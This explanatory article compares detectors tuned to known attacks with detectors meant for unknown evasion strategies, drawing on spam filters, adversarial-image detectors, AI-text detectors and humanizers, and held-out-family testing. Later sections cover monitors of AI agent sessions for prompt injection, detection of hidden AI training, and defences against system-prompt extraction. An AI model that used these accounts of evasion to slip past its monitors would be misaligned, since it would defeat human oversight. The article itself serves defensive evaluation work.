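# Detectors built for unknown evasion strategies, compared with detectors tuned to known attacks

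## What is an evasion-agnostic detector?

A detector is a program that flags some inputs and lets the rest pass. Email spam filters are the most familiar kind. Others detect malware, forged video, AI-written text or misuse of a chatbot, and some recent ones detect computers that are secretly training an AI model. In each case, some people want the detector to pass inputs it should flag.

Spam filtering shows the usual cycle of detection and evasion. Early filters judged a message by its words, and they worked well until spammers began to pad messages with words typical of legitimate mail and break up giveaway words with punctuation. Filter makers adjusted, and spammers switched to new tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this as a never-ending game in which the only remedy at the time was to rebuild the filter by hand after each round.

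The spammer here is an *evader*, a person or system that alters an input to get it past a detector. Each way of doing this is an *evasion strategy*, and similar strategies form a *strategy family*. For example, padding with long words and padding with short words belong to one family, while replacing words with synonyms belongs to another. An *attack-tuned detector* learns from examples of known strategies. An *evasion-agnostic detector* is designed to work without advance knowledge of which strategy the evader will use. Both kinds must also handle *ordinary data*, meaning inputs that nobody has altered to evade detection, including innocent inputs edited or reformatted for other reasons.

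### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input a number, the *score*, and flag the input if its score is above a *threshold*. Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, then the standard method for detecting spam. Each word contributes the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. The score is the sum of these contributions, plus a term for how common spam is overall. A word like "free" raises the score and a word from an academic discussion lowers it, so an evader can keep the sales pitch unchanged and pad the message with words that lower the score.

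The right threshold depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. In one of their settings, the filter earned one point for each correct decision, lost one point for each missed spam message and lost ten for each blocked legitimate message. Under that scoring, it should flag a message only when spam is more than 5.5 times as likely as legitimate mail. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000 points, the odds must exceed 500 to 1. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, the stricter threshold raised the number of missed spam messages from 94 to 165 and cut the number of blocked legitimate messages from two to one.

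Two rates describe this trade-off. The *true-positive rate* is the share of target inputs (those the detector should flag) that it flags, here 80% at the looser threshold and 66% at the stricter one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent inputs that it flags, here 0.08% and 0.04%. Both rates depend on the threshold, so a true-positive rate is of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

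Researchers often measure a detector's performance with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it is a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random target input above a random innocent one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance. However, nearly all of this area comes from false-positive rates too high for any operator to accept.

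### Why the false-positive rate matters so much

Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive and 1,000 of them are targets. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% correctly flags 950 targets and wrongly flags 990 of the other 99,000 inputs. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though its AUROC must be at least 0.94 (its ROC curve reaches 95% at a false-positive rate of 1% and never falls after that). Catching all 1,000 targets would hardly help, because there would still be 990 false flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 99 false flags, and about nine in ten flags would then be correct.

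*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. The field seems to have been slow to learn this. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised false alarms on roughly 1 innocent event in 100, and that only rare ones got down to 1 in 1,000, which are the rates in the two cases just worked through.

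Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) and judged that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They recommend computing the area under the curve only up to a false-positive rate that an operator could tolerate.

When an evasive alteration lowers the scores of target inputs, the operator must either accept more misses or lower the threshold and accept more false flags. A detector can catch more disguised inputs merely by flagging more of everything, so any comparison between an attack-tuned and an evasion-agnostic detector needs to hold the false-positive rate fixed.

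### Two training aims

To train a detector $f$ is to adjust it until its *loss* is small. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the detector's output on an input $x$ departs from the correct label $y$. Suppose the makers know $K$ evasion strategies, and write $a_k(x)$ for the input $x$ after strategy $k$ has changed it. An attack-tuned detector then has this aim:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(a_k(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

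The goal is to find the detector with the smallest average loss over all inputs and all the strategies on the list. The list normally includes leaving the input alone, so that the detector still catches undisguised targets. Innocent inputs stay unchanged.

The other aim replaces the list with a *threat set* $N(x)$, which contains every altered version of $x$ that the makers assume an evader could produce, along with $x$ itself:

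$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

The aim is to choose the detector with the smallest average loss when each input is altered in whichever way, among those in the set, causes the largest loss. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) calls this average loss the expected adversarial risk. Training to minimise it is *worst-case training*. In practice, researchers approximate this by *adversarial training*, which repeatedly alters inputs to fool the current version of the detector and trains on the results.

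A detector can have a low average loss and still have a high worst-case loss. Suppose a spam message has ten possible disguises and the filter catches nine of them. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.1 and the largest loss is 1. The average matters if the evader picks a disguise at random, because they get through one time in ten. The largest loss matters if the evader can try all ten, because they will always find the one that works. The threat set can also include disguises that nobody has used yet, which a list of known strategies by definition leaves out.

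### Detection as a game

The idea of training against an opponent's best move came into spam filtering from game theory. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the evader gains something whenever a spam message gets through and pays a cost for each change to it. The evader looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. The filter can run the same calculation backwards. Write $A(x)$ for what the evader's best plan turns an original message $x$ into. Then

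$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

which says that the chance of a spammer sending $x'$ is the total chance of all the original messages that the plan would turn into $x'$. An innocent-looking message becomes suspect if many likely spam messages would end up looking exactly like it.

In the experiment, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before any evasion and all 481 when the evader could add up to 20 words. The filter that anticipated the padding missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the evader replaced words with synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

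The filter knew which changes the spammer could make, how much each would reduce the spammer's gain and what a delivered message was worth, so this result doesn't show success against an unknown strategy. The simulated spammer also assumed that the filter wasn't anticipating its changes. The filter had no false positives because, in the model, a spammer always disguises a message when it can do so at little loss, so a message that looks like blatant spam is probably legitimate. Taken literally, the formula lets undisguised spam through whenever its sender could have disguised it at little loss. When both sides kept adapting, the word-padding game never settled. The padding words became suspicious, the spammer dropped them, they came to look innocent again and the spammer went back to them.

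Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, changed the order of play. In their model the filter moves first and commits to its settings $w$, and the sender, who can observe or probe the filter, then responds. Economists call this leader-follower arrangement a Stackelberg game. The filter should choose

$$w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}_w} \; \text{cost}(w, D)$$

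where $\mathcal{D}_w$ contains the responses that suit the sender best once the settings are $w$. In words: pick the settings that cost the filter least after the sender has done whatever is best for the sender (the maximum only covers the case where several responses suit the sender equally well).

Worst-case training is the special case in which the sender gains exactly what the filter loses. This seldom describes real evaders. A fraudster, for example, wants money, and any harm to the detector's statistics is incidental. Brückner and Scheffer therefore warn that preparing for the most harmful move can be too pessimistic.

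Their tests partly support this. They trained filters on small samples of old mail and tested them on later mail from four collections, in date order. A leader-follower filter that assumed the sender only wanted the mail delivered did significantly better than a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. The version that assumed the worst case also beat the standard classifier, 50 to 8, but lost to the milder version, 48 to 9. On the collection that covered the shortest period, most methods performed about the same, presumably because the spam had little time to change.

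However, the later mail in these tests was historical, and its senders had been evading the filters of their own day without ever encountering the ones being tested. The experiment therefore mostly measured resistance to *distribution shift*, a change between the data a detector learned from and the data it encounters in use. An *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, is a harder test. Dalvi and colleagues had already pointed out that methods for tracking gradual change are not enough, because they allow the data to change over time but not in ways that depend on the detector itself.

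### What "agnostic" can mean

No detector can withstand every conceivable alteration, so "agnostic" is a matter of degree. Dai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the threat set used in training with the one the evader actually has. If the training threat set contains the evader's whole set, the evader is "foreseen", and the expected worst-case loss in use cannot exceed the one for the training threat set. If the evader's set contains the whole training threat set and more, the evader is "unforeseen". The loss in use is then at least as large as the loss for the training threat set, and the definitions put no limit on how much larger. They note that the gap may be infinite for an evader with no limits. If the two sets overlap but neither contains the other, neither inequality need hold.

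Even detectors described as assuming nothing about the evasion strategy depend on some assumptions about the attack. *EVAX* (2026) describes a hardware detector for microarchitectural attacks, which exploit the inner workings of a processor. Its threat model assumes "no specific evasion strategy" and gives the attacker a similar detector to practise on, but it still requires that the altered program be legal and that the attack still work. This is a mild and reasonable assumption, since an evader gains nothing if the attack no longer works, but the rest of the design depends on assumptions of this kind.

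It also matters how different a strategy must be to count as unknown. *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* (2024), a survey of defences for image classifiers and similar models, says that unseen attacks should differ in principle as much as possible from those used in training, so the same attack with new parameters does not count. The usual check is a *held-out-family test*, in which the developers leave one whole strategy family out of training and then test the detector on it.

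*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate unknown evasion strategies from known ones. Its detector uses physical signals from computing hardware to recognise AI training. One version learned only from 930 recordings of undisguised work, while another also learned from three evasion strategies and was tested on a fourth. On the hardest of the four, a light form of training diluted with other work, detection rose from 30–74% with the first version to 48–88% with the second. Leaving out evasion examples therefore did not make the first version robust, and examples of known strategies helped the second detect one it had not seen. However, those examples included dilution of ordinary training, which is closely related to the strategy left out, so it is debatable whether that strategy was a new family or a variation on a known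 one.

Researchers have tried four main designs, which rest on different assumptions. Worst-case training depends on developers being able to specify a threat set broad enough to include what evaders will actually do. An *anomaly detector* learns what ordinary data look like and flags departures, which helps only if disguised inputs still look unusual. Other detectors rely on features that an evader cannot change without giving up the goal, such as the processor traces that *PerSpectron* (2026) uses to spot attacks, or the physical signs of computation that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats as impossible to suppress without aborting the training. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several detectors into one decision, in the hope that an alteration that gets past one will not get past the rest.

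## Why do detectors tuned to known attacks miss new ones?

All four designs are meant to fix the same weakness. A detector can perfectly separate known attacks from ordinary data and still miss a new attack, because many boundaries fit the training examples equally well and only some of them would also catch the new attack.

### Many boundaries fit the same examples

Suppose a detector looks for photographs that someone has altered to fool an image-recognition program. It measures two features of each photograph, the graininess $g$ and the blurring of edges $b$, on scales where ordinary photographs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The only attack its makers know of adds grain. It moves photographs to between 3.5 and 4.5 on graininess and leaves the blurring alone. Now take all the rules of the form

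$$\text{flag the photograph if} \quad g + c\,b > 2$$

where $c$ is a number that training has to choose. If $c$ is 0, the rule ignores blurring. If $c$ is 1, blurring counts against the photograph, and if $c$ is −1 it counts in its favour. None of these three rules makes any mistakes on the training examples, and nor does any other rule with $c$ between −3 and 3.

Then a new attack blurs edges and adds no grain, so photographs move to between 3.5 and 4.5 on blurring. The rule with $c=1$ flags all of them, while the rules with $c=0$ and $c=-1$ flag none. Catching every blurred photograph requires $c$ to be above about 0.71, which leaves less than two-fifths of the range that gave perfect results in training. The training loss gives no reason to pick a value from that part. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier that picks the boundary with the widest gap on either side, would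 choose $c=0$ and miss every blurred photograph, because blurring carries no information in the training examples.

The rule with $c=-1$ does worse than random guessing on the blurred photographs. It scores them around −4 and ordinary photographs around 0, so the blurred ones appear less suspicious than the ordinary ones.

Adding blurred photographs to the training examples would fix this problem. But real detectors use hundreds or thousands of features, and another attack can always change one that the known attacks left alone. Some attacks also defeat every rule based on a straight boundary. If an evader made photographs much smoother than ordinary ones (graininess around −4), no straight boundary could separate the ordinary photographs from both the smooth and the grainy ones. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues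 (2025) likewise criticize earlier detectors of altered images for learning a fixed boundary between clean images and known attacks, then struggling with other attacks.

### Train on one attack, test on another

Altered images are convenient for testing whether detectors tuned to known attacks miss new ones. The changes to their pixels are too small for a person to notice but make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have many standard algorithms for computing these changes, so they can train a detector on the output of one algorithm and test it on the others.

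Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, trained three detectors on the simplest and quickest attack and tested them on seven others. For comparison, they also trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on. One detector uses only statistics of the image's pixels. Another, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far the classifier's internal activity is from its usual range. The third, their own transport detector, follows how the classifier's internal representation of an image moves from layer to layer.

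The table shows the accuracy (%) of two of the detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Half the test images were altered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attack in the test | Pixel statistics, trained on this attack | Pixel statistics, trained on the simple attack | Transport, trained on this attack | Transport, trained on the simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 94.3 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 89.3 |
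| BIM | 95.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| AutoAttack | 88.8 | 51.8 | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| DeepFool | 99.8 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.9 | 50.8 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7 | 52.1 | 99.9 | 93.0 |
| Boundary attack | 92.1 | 59.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 |

The pixel-statistics detector caught Auto-PGD and BIM, which are variants of the simple attack, almost as well as if it had been trained on them. On four of the other five attacks, it did little better than guessing.

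Pixel statistics can identify DeepFool images 99.8% of the time when the training examples include them, so the choice of features does not explain the failure. A boundary that catches both attacks must also exist, because flagging every image that either trained detector flags would catch both, though with somewhat more false positives. Training on the simple attack did not push the detector toward such a boundary. This result matches the two-feature example about as closely as real data can.

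The transport detector transferred much better. It relies on the idea that an altered image starts out close to clean images of its own kind but ends up classified with another kind, so it has to leave the usual path somewhere in the network, whichever algorithm produced it. Still, on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images fell from 97.0% to 78.2% when the detector had trained only on the simple attack. Its false-positive rate was always below 5% on attacks it had trained on and below 10% on the others, but a detector with a rate near 10% would be useless where altered images are rare.

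Karkar and colleagues also tried retraining the image classifier so that clean and altered images would be easier to tell apart. This generally helped with attacks in the detector's training set, but it helped less with new ones and sometimes made detection worse. They argue that retraining reduced the variation in the known attack's features, so the detector fitted that attack too closely.

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reported what looks like nearly perfect transfer. They started from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, and adjusted a small part of it to tell clean face photographs from altered ones. They trained it on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on all eight. For six of the attacks, training on any one gave at least 99.5% accuracy on all six.

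All eight attacks are of one kind. They use the gradient of the classifier's error, which shows how to change each pixel to make the error larger, and six of them differ mainly in refinements such as a random starting point or several small steps. The least similar attack, TIPIM, hides faces from recognition systems. After training on the single-step attack FGSM, the detector had a macro-F1 of 84.4% on TIPIM, compared with 98.1% after training on TIPIM itself. (F1 combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over clean and altered images.) The FGSM-trained detector's accuracy on TIPIM was higher, at 94.5%, presumably because the test set had many more images of one class than of the other.

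Training on another attack, TIFGSM, raised macro-F1 on TIPIM to 96.7% but lowered it to about 94% on the other six. The eight attacks seem to fall into two groups, and detectors transfer well within each group but less well between them. Detectors also transferred less well when the alterations were faint. When the alterations were twice as strong, the detector trained on FGSM scored 98.8% on TIPIM.

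Zhang and colleagues describe their method as anomaly detection, but they trained it on labelled examples of altered images, so it is a detector tuned to known attacks, with very good features. They did not test it on any of the five attacks where the pixel-statistics detector had failed badly.

Both experiments suggest that a detector transfers better to a new attack when that attack resembles the old one in the features the detector uses. DeepFool images have very different pixel statistics from the simple attack's images, but take a fairly similar path through the network. Because transfer depends on similarity, leaving out one of six near-identical attacks would be a poor test of how well a detector handles an unseen attack family.

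### Retraining against last year's evasions

Text detectors show the same pattern when someone is actively trying to evade them. ELOQUENT 2026, a research competition, included a task in which entrants submitted AI-written text meant to pass as human-written. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the winning entry, from the University of Technology Sydney, and the detectors the team built to develop it.

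One of these detectors, trained on the competition's standard training data, had an AUROC of 0.9994 on similar text but missed between 57% and 99% of texts disguised with the previous year's winning method, depending on which AI model had written them. It was confidently wrong about them, much like the rule that counted blurring in a photograph's favour, and assigned a probability of about 0.001 that a disguised text was AI-written.

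Galat and Rizoiu then trained a new detector on AI text that included examples of the old evasions. It missed at most 2.5% of the disguised texts, with a false-positive rate of up to 4% on human writing. They conclude that retraining easily defeats the old evasions, and these results support that. However, the new detector's miss rate was 50 to 74 percentage points lower on disguised texts than on undisguised AI texts, which implies that it missed more than half of the undisguised ones. Galat and Rizoiu interpret this as the evasion backfiring, but it could equally mean that the new detector was poor at catching undisguised AI text.

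Next they had an AI model write in styles that the training data hardly covered. They tested a stricter version of the retrained detector on evasion strategies left out of its training, and it missed 40% to 80% of these texts, compared with 1.5% for the old method. They then added about 1,000 passages in the unfamiliar style to the training data, but the miss rate for the most successful strategy rose from 80% to 85%. They had predicted that it would fall to 20% or less.

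But humans wrote all the added passages. The detector learned from them that human writing can have this style, but it had no examples of AI writing in the same style to compare them with. In the two-feature example, this would be like adding innocent blurred photographs to the training set to catch the blurring attack. So the failure doesn't show that the detector couldn't learn to catch the new strategy from examples of it, which is how the old strategies were countered. Galat and Rizoiu published their prompts so that others could try training detectors on such examples.

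The retrained detector caught several other odd styles, so being unusual was not enough to escape it. It also missed less than 1% of the texts that imitated the human passages in its training data. Detectors trained only on the competition's data caught most of the texts that got past the retrained one, but missed most texts of certain other kinds that it caught. One style usually got past both, but otherwise their blind spots were nearly opposite, which suggests that the blind spots came from the training data and not from anything inherently hard about the texts. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the tests of new styles covered only 20 topics, in English, mostly with text from a single AI model.

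### Evidence that training on known tools carries over

Some evidence suggests, however, that a detector can catch attacks it was not trained on. Websites called humanizers rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human-written. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) claim that a detector trained on the output of some humanizers can also catch the output of others. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector.

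They examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, sorted them into three tiers by writing quality, and used only the best tier for training. They ran both human and AI documents through the tools and kept the original labels, so a humanized human essay still counted as human. They wanted the detector to learn to ignore the rewriting and classify the original text. Humanized text was only 0.68% of the training data, so they repeated it 18 times to partly compensate.

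Adding humanized text to a detector's training data improved its detection of humanized AI essays by less than three percentage points when the false-positive rate was fixed at 5%. The version trained without humanized text caught 95.7% of these essays, and the full version caught 98.3%. At each version's default threshold, the gain was much larger, from 73% to 97%, but the false-positive rate also rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. Most of that larger gain therefore came from flagging more text of every kind.

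The Pangram detector that caught 95.7% had never trained on humanized text. At the same false-positive rate, GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, caught 60%, and Binoculars, an open-source one, caught 28%. Pangram's detector was a large language model trained on text from many AI models and many genres of human writing. It seems that broad training on ordinary examples can narrow the choice of boundaries a good deal, even without evasion examples.

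Masrour and colleagues also built a humanizer to beat their own detector by training a language model on rewrites that had escaped it. The detector still caught 93% of the humanizer's output at its default threshold. This is a harder test than most, although the humanizer made only one round of attempts. Their broader claim about unseen tools is difficult to check because they don't report separate results for tools inside and outside the training set.

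Independent support comes from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 human passages in six genres, had four AI models write matching ones, and ran all the AI passages through a commercial humanizer. Pangram still caught nearly 100% of the longer passages and missed only slightly more of the shorter ones. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones. GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. On the original human passages, Pangram's false-positive rate was below 1% in every genre, so it was not catching AI text merely by flagging everything. (Jabarian and Imas did choose each detector's threshold using the same passages, which flatters all of them.)

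This is good evidence that a commercial detector can withstand a real evasion tool, but weaker evidence that it can withstand an unknown one. The humanizer used is in the tier from which Pangram's staff drew their training data, so it was probably a known attack for Pangram.

### Imitating an author's style

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of the same three commercial detectors available in June 2026 against a different strategy, imitating a particular author's style. It collected 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 authors. Three leading AI models then read samples of each author's writing and wrote new pieces in that style. The same models also wrote on the same topics from a short, plain prompt, which gave 297 AI passages of each type. The table shows the share of human passages each detector wrongly flagged and the share of imitations it missed.

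| Detector | Error | Blogs | Fiction | Scientific writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram | Imitations missed | 4% | 1% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | Imitations missed | 6% | 2% | 24% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | Human text flagged | 1% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Originality.ai | Imitations missed | 19% | 5% | 29% | 18% |

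None of the detectors missed more than 1% of the plainly prompted passages in any genre, so scientific writing alone was not the difficulty. The detectors missed 24% to 29% of scientific passages only when the AI was imitating someone. For one combination of detector and AI model, the miss rate reached 48%, though on just 33 passages. Pangram's resistance to rewriting tools evidently did not extend to imitation, although nobody outside the company knows how much imitation its training data included.

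Originality.ai missed few imitations in fiction partly because it flagged more fiction in general, including one in ten human-written pieces. Pangram and GPTZero had no false positives in 495 passages, but that is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 0.6%.

Some of the misses also depend on how verdicts are counted. Pangram and GPTZero can return a verdict of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because no passage was part human and part AI. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. The test used Pangram version 3.3.2. Clubic's *Comment les détecteurs d'IA devinent-ils qu'un texte vient de ChatGPT ?* describes the newer version 4, which may do better or worse.

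Galat and Rizoiu's retrained detector caught almost all imitations of human writing, but their test differed from Epoch AI's in two ways. Their imitations copied passages from the detector's own training data, where it had plenty of examples to learn from, while most of Epoch AI's 99 authors were probably not in the commercial detectors' training sets. The thresholds also differed, and a detector that wrongly flags up to 4% of human writing can catch imitations that one with a stricter threshold would miss.

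## How can a detector be tested against strategies its makers have not seen?

Evaluators can't test a detector on an evasion strategy that doesn't exist yet, so they usually hold out one family of known strategies while developing the detector and then test it on that family. It is easy to run this held-out-family test in a way that makes a detector look better than it is.

### Leaving out one family at a time

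The full procedure has six steps.

1. Sort the known strategies into families, so that strategies that work in similar ways end up together.
2. Pick one family and remove it from everything used to build the detector, including the examples used to choose its settings and any written instructions it receives.
3. Train the detector on the remaining families and on ordinary data.
4. Set the threshold to give an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, on innocent inputs kept aside for this purpose, and then leave it alone.
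5. Measure the true-positive rate on the missing family, and the false-positive rate on innocent inputs that are new to the detector.
6. Put the family back, remove the next one and start again with a fresh detector.

Write $f_{-j}$ for the detector built without family $j$ and $t_{-j}$ for its threshold. The test then gives one result for each family:

$$\text{TPR}_j = \Pr\big(f_{-j}(x) > t_{-j} \;\big|\; x \text{ comes from family } j\big)$$

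Each result is the chance that the detector flags an input from the family it never trained on. The mean of these results is a fair guide to how well the detector will catch new families if they resemble the known ones. The lowest result matters more if an evader can try several families.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, followed much of this procedure for detectors that monitor AI agents. These agents are language models that read files, run commands and use other software on a person's behalf. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions of one agent, many of which contained planted malicious code or instructions. Each recording has two kinds of evidence. The first is the application record, which contains the agent's transcript and the list of tools it was offered. The second is the system calls, which are the requests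 that programs make to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network.

They sorted the attacks into seven families, such as credential theft, resource exhaustion and prompt injection (planted text that hijacks the agent). When they held out a family, they also held out the harmless sessions that used the same tools, so a detector could not do well just by recognising tools from harmless sessions in its training data. For comparison, they ran a matched test in which every kind of attack appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows the mean AUROC of two of their ten detectors. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and works on numerical features, while Llama-3.1-8B is a language model they fine-tuned to read the evidence as text.

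| Detector | Evidence | Matched test | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Application record | 0.922 | 0.703 |
| XGBoost | System calls | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Application record | 0.925 | 0.688 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | System calls | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.984 | 0.791 |

With both kinds of evidence, XGBoost ranked a malicious session below an innocent one about 1% of the time in the matched test and 15% of the time on held-out families. The matched test was also a poor guide to choosing a design. In that test, the language model did slightly better with both kinds of evidence than with system calls alone, but on held-out families it did much worse with both.

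These means over seven families can hide a near-total failure on one of them. King and colleagues give separate results for another detector, a small language model trained on summaries of the system calls. Its mean AUROC was 0.836, but it ranged from 0.997 on attacks that plant something lasting to 0.606 on prompt injection. The lowest result has a standard error of 0.089, so it is not clearly better than guessing.

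The families here are kinds of attack rather than ways of disguising one attack, so the experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than about evasion. King and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out some attacks that neither kind of evidence can reveal, such as signals hidden in the timing of requests. The detector's worst result is therefore the worst only among families it had some chance of catching.

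### When the missing family is not really missing

The most obvious mistake is to train a detector on every attack family used to test it and then claim that it works against any attack. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake in *NeuroTrace*. Their detector records which parts of an image classifier become active for an image and how those parts connect, and a second network uses this record to judge whether someone has altered the image. After training on a mixture of six attacks, the detector was at least 99.75% accurate on each of them. They decline to call this result "attack-agnostic" because the detector had trained on examples of all six.

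Ben Hmida and colleagues also ran a stricter test. Three of the attacks need access to the classifier's internals and three do not, so they trained the detector on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was still between 96.7% and 100%. However, attacks grouped by what the evader knows may still produce similar images. All six could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, which Ben Hmida and colleagues describe as relatively strong. A detector that had only learned to recognise heavily altered images would do well whichever group it was trained on. Detectors of altered face photographs transferred less well when the alterations were faint, so a test with smaller changes would be more convincing.

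Nearly perfect results on held-out attack families may mean that those families closely resemble the ones used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a detector built to protect the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Someone trying to extract these instructions often asks for them repeatedly in different words. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, and picks out unusually large and tight clusters of linked queries. A neural network then classifies each cluster as an attack or as an innocent user refining a request.

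Nayan and colleagues held out each of four published attack methods in turn. The detector caught between 99.9% and 100% of the attacks, with a mean of 99.98%, and raised no false alarms. But the network that judges the clusters receives only the strength of each link and the pattern the links make, not the queries themselves. If all four methods work by producing many variants of similar requests, their clusters will look much alike, and the held-out method will resemble the other three in every feature the network uses. This similarity is more likely because Nayan and colleagues ran the released versions of all four methods at their default settings.

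The held-out test also seems to have been easier than the main one, which is another reason for caution. In the main test, they mixed queries from the same four methods into ordinary traffic, with nine innocent queries for each malicious one. The detector caught between 91.1% and 100% of the malicious queries, and its false-positive rate reached 3.4%. Unfamiliar attacks should normally be harder to catch than that. The held-out test was probably easier because it used ready-made clusters, while in the main test the detector had to build its clusters from mixed traffic. So the 99.98% is decent evidence that AdvGuard doesn't depend on the quirks of one attack method, but it gives little evidence of how AdvGuard would handle an attack whose queries don't resemble each other.

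Families can also share an author. King and colleagues wrote the malicious code for their tampered tools themselves and, for safety, used fake credentials and reserved network addresses. The fine-tuned Llama model's input included the addresses each session contacted and the names of files in the temporary folder. When the researchers masked these and retrained the model, its mean AUROC on held-out families fell from 0.922 to 0.759, almost the same as XGBoost's 0.750 on system calls. XGBoost was given only counts, with no names or addresses. Most of the language model's advantage therefore seems to have come from the names and addresses.

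Some of that advantage may be genuine, because a strange destination or file name is a real clue and the masking removed those clues too. The reserved addresses cannot explain much of the advantage, since only 2.7% of malicious sessions contacted them. But if a research team names its planted files consistently, those names can recur in every family, and an outside evader has no reason to use them.

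A detector can also come to depend on the laboratory's set-up, and holding out attack families does not reveal this. TabPFN, another detector that uses numerical features, had a mean AUROC of 0.874 on held-out families. When King and colleagues tested it on sessions from a different agent running in different software, its mean fell to 0.662, even though this time it had trained on the attack families it was tested on. They traced the failure to a count of files in the temporary folder. The original software always put some there, but the count was zero in 57% of the new sessions.

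Language models used as detectors without further training raise a different problem, because a family can be "unseen" only in the sense that it's absent from the labelled examples they are given. King and colleagues gave three such models labelled examples from the other families, along with written descriptions of common attacks. The descriptions stayed the same whichever family was held out, so they could cover that family too. The descriptions raised the models' mean AUROC on held-out families by 0.12 to 0.16 when the models had both kinds of evidence. It's unclear how much of this gain came from describing the held-out family, and the models may also have read about all these attacks in their original training.

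### Fixing the threshold first

Suppose innocent inputs always score below 0.3 and known attacks always score above 0.9, so the makers set the threshold halfway between, at 0.6. If the inputs from a new family of attacks all score 0.5, the AUROC for that family is 1, because they all score higher than every innocent input, yet the detector catches none of them. A tester who lowers the threshold to 0.4 after seeing these scores will report perfect detection. An operator has no examples of the new family and so can't adjust the threshold this way. If the makers had instead used only innocent inputs and set the threshold at 0.3, the detector would have caught the new family.

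King and colleagues reported how many attacks four of their detectors caught with false-positive rates capped at 1%, 5% and 10%. They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds on the test data, and describe the figures as illustrations of what the detectors can do. The figures also come from a matched test, so they are not estimates for unfamiliar attacks. The results do show how much the cap matters. One untrained language model caught 73% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.3%, but only 0.7% of attacks when the cap was 5%, because it had given many sessions the same score and no threshold in between was available.

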